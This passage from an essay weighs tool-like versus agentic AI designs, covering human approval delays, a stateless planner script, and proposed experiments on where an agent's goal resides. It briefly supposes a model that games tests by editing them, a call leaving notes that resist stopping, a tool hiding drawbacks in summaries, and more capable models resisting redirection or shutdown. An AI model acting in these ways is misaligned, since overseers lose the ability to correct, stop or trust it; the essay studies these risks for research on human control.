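The delay from waiting for a person becomes more noticeable as models get faster. Branwen makes this point with Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process can save at most the time that part takes. If the model needs a minute for each of the 200 steps, the whole job takes 20 hours. An instant model would reduce this only to 16.7 hours, whereas removing the person would reduce it to 3.3. A company whose competitors have removed the person would be under pressure to do the same.

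But a person doesn't have to make all 200 decisions. Roychoudhury (2025), in *Agentic AI for Software*, describes software tasks as full of micro-decisions that an agent can make, and considers working out the developer's intentions the core difficulty. The model could open files and run harmless queries without asking. If the engineer made only the 20 decisions that changed the direction of the investigation, the waiting time would fall to 100 minutes. The model would then run short agent loops between her decisions, which is a compromise between a tool and an agent.

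With a tight deadline, waiting can make the job impossible. Between 3:00 and the bank's deadline at 6:00, the engineer has time for at most 36 five-minute decisions. Drexler accepts that the need for speed can favour direct AI control of tactical tasks, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. He expects people to keep the strategic decisions, which are less urgent and often have ambiguous criteria. In his view, a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and people can approve a strategy in advance that allows fast responses. This wouldn't work if a surprise required an entirely new strategy within seconds, but he thinks such surprises will be rare.

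A person can also make the results worse. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which players use computers during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Branwen, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

The same could happen in software. Suppose a model picks a bad next step 5% of the time. A reviewer corrects half of these, but also replaces 4% of the good steps with bad ones. The share of bad steps rises to 6.3%. Requiring approval might still be worthwhile before an irreversible action, where one mistake can do more harm than a hundred wasted queries.

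### A planner that starts afresh each time

Another arrangement avoids the delay of waiting for a person, without letting any model run for long. Before each step, a script makes a new model call containing the goal, a record of the work so far, and a request for one action. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the record. Each call lasts less than a minute and has no memory of the others.

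By Soares's definition, the arrangement as a whole is still goal-directed. If the database refuses a query, the next call includes the refusal and the model tries something else. An ordinary agent loop works almost the same way, since each turn is a new request that includes the history. So when the work is divided into short calls, the goal is still present in the text that the script sends each time.

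Some programmers already work like this. Lulla and colleagues describe the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, which Geoffrey Huntley published in July 2025. A one-line script repeatedly starts a coding agent with the same prompt. Each time, the agent begins with an empty context and relies on files for a record of earlier progress. Each run contains its own agent loop, but the script and the files keep the work going overnight.

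Keeping the goal as text lets people read the record, edit the goal or stop the script. If the engineer replaces "repair the export" with "write up what you have found", a model that works toward whatever goal it is given will write the report.

Her control is weaker if the model has tendencies of its own. If training has taught a model to make tests pass by changing the tests, the model may do so in every call, because a fresh context doesn't undo the training. An earlier call can also influence later ones through the record, for instance by leaving a note not to stop until the export works.

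Researchers could find out where the goal is by changing the written goal halfway through every run. In some runs they would also switch to a differently trained model, and in others a person would rewrite the notes as a plain list of facts. If the actions follow the new goal immediately, the goal was in the text. If the old goal persists except in the runs with a new model, it probably came from the first model's training. If it persists except in the runs with rewritten notes, it was in the notes.

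### Evidence that each side could accept

Existing experiments provide more evidence about choice than about whether a single system has to do everything. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, teams solved more tasks when the manager model could revise its plan. But the manager only planned and separate workers acted, so one system didn't have to do both.

A direct test would compare two arrangements with the same model, tools and budget. In one, a continuous agent would plan, act and judge its own results. In the other, separate calls would do the planning, acting and judging, connected only by a short written record. The record would have to leave out some of the history, because if every call received all of it, the two arrangements would be nearly identical.

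Drexler sees no clear technical advantage in the single agent. His view would be weakened if the agent repeatedly beat the separate calls by a wide margin on tasks without tight deadlines. Branwen expects agents' advantage over tools to grow as tasks get harder, so it would be evidence against his view if the separate calls kept up as difficulty increased.

Karnofsky's proposal depends on whether people can judge a tool's recommendations. Branwen relays researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary might leave out a drawback that matters to people. Researchers could test this by planting bad recommendations among good ones and counting how many the engineers catch. If engineers missed most of them, or caught them only by redoing the whole investigation, requiring a tool to explain each action before anyone takes it would offer little protection.

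Soares writes that it would be at least an extreme surprise if AI began to succeed at long tasks without also showing more behaviour that looks like wanting. Testing this requires saying in advance whether the engineer, the script or the models should show that behaviour. If all three count together, every success confirms the claim, because finishing a long task despite obstacles already meets the definition. A prediction that could more easily be proved wrong is that models that are better at long tasks will also be harder to redirect or stop midway. If the best models switched goals as readily as weaker ones, the part of Soares's argument that matters for human control would look doubtful. If resistance rose steadily with ability, even under a script that gave each call a fresh start, dividing the work into small calls would be a much weaker safeguard than Drexler hopes.
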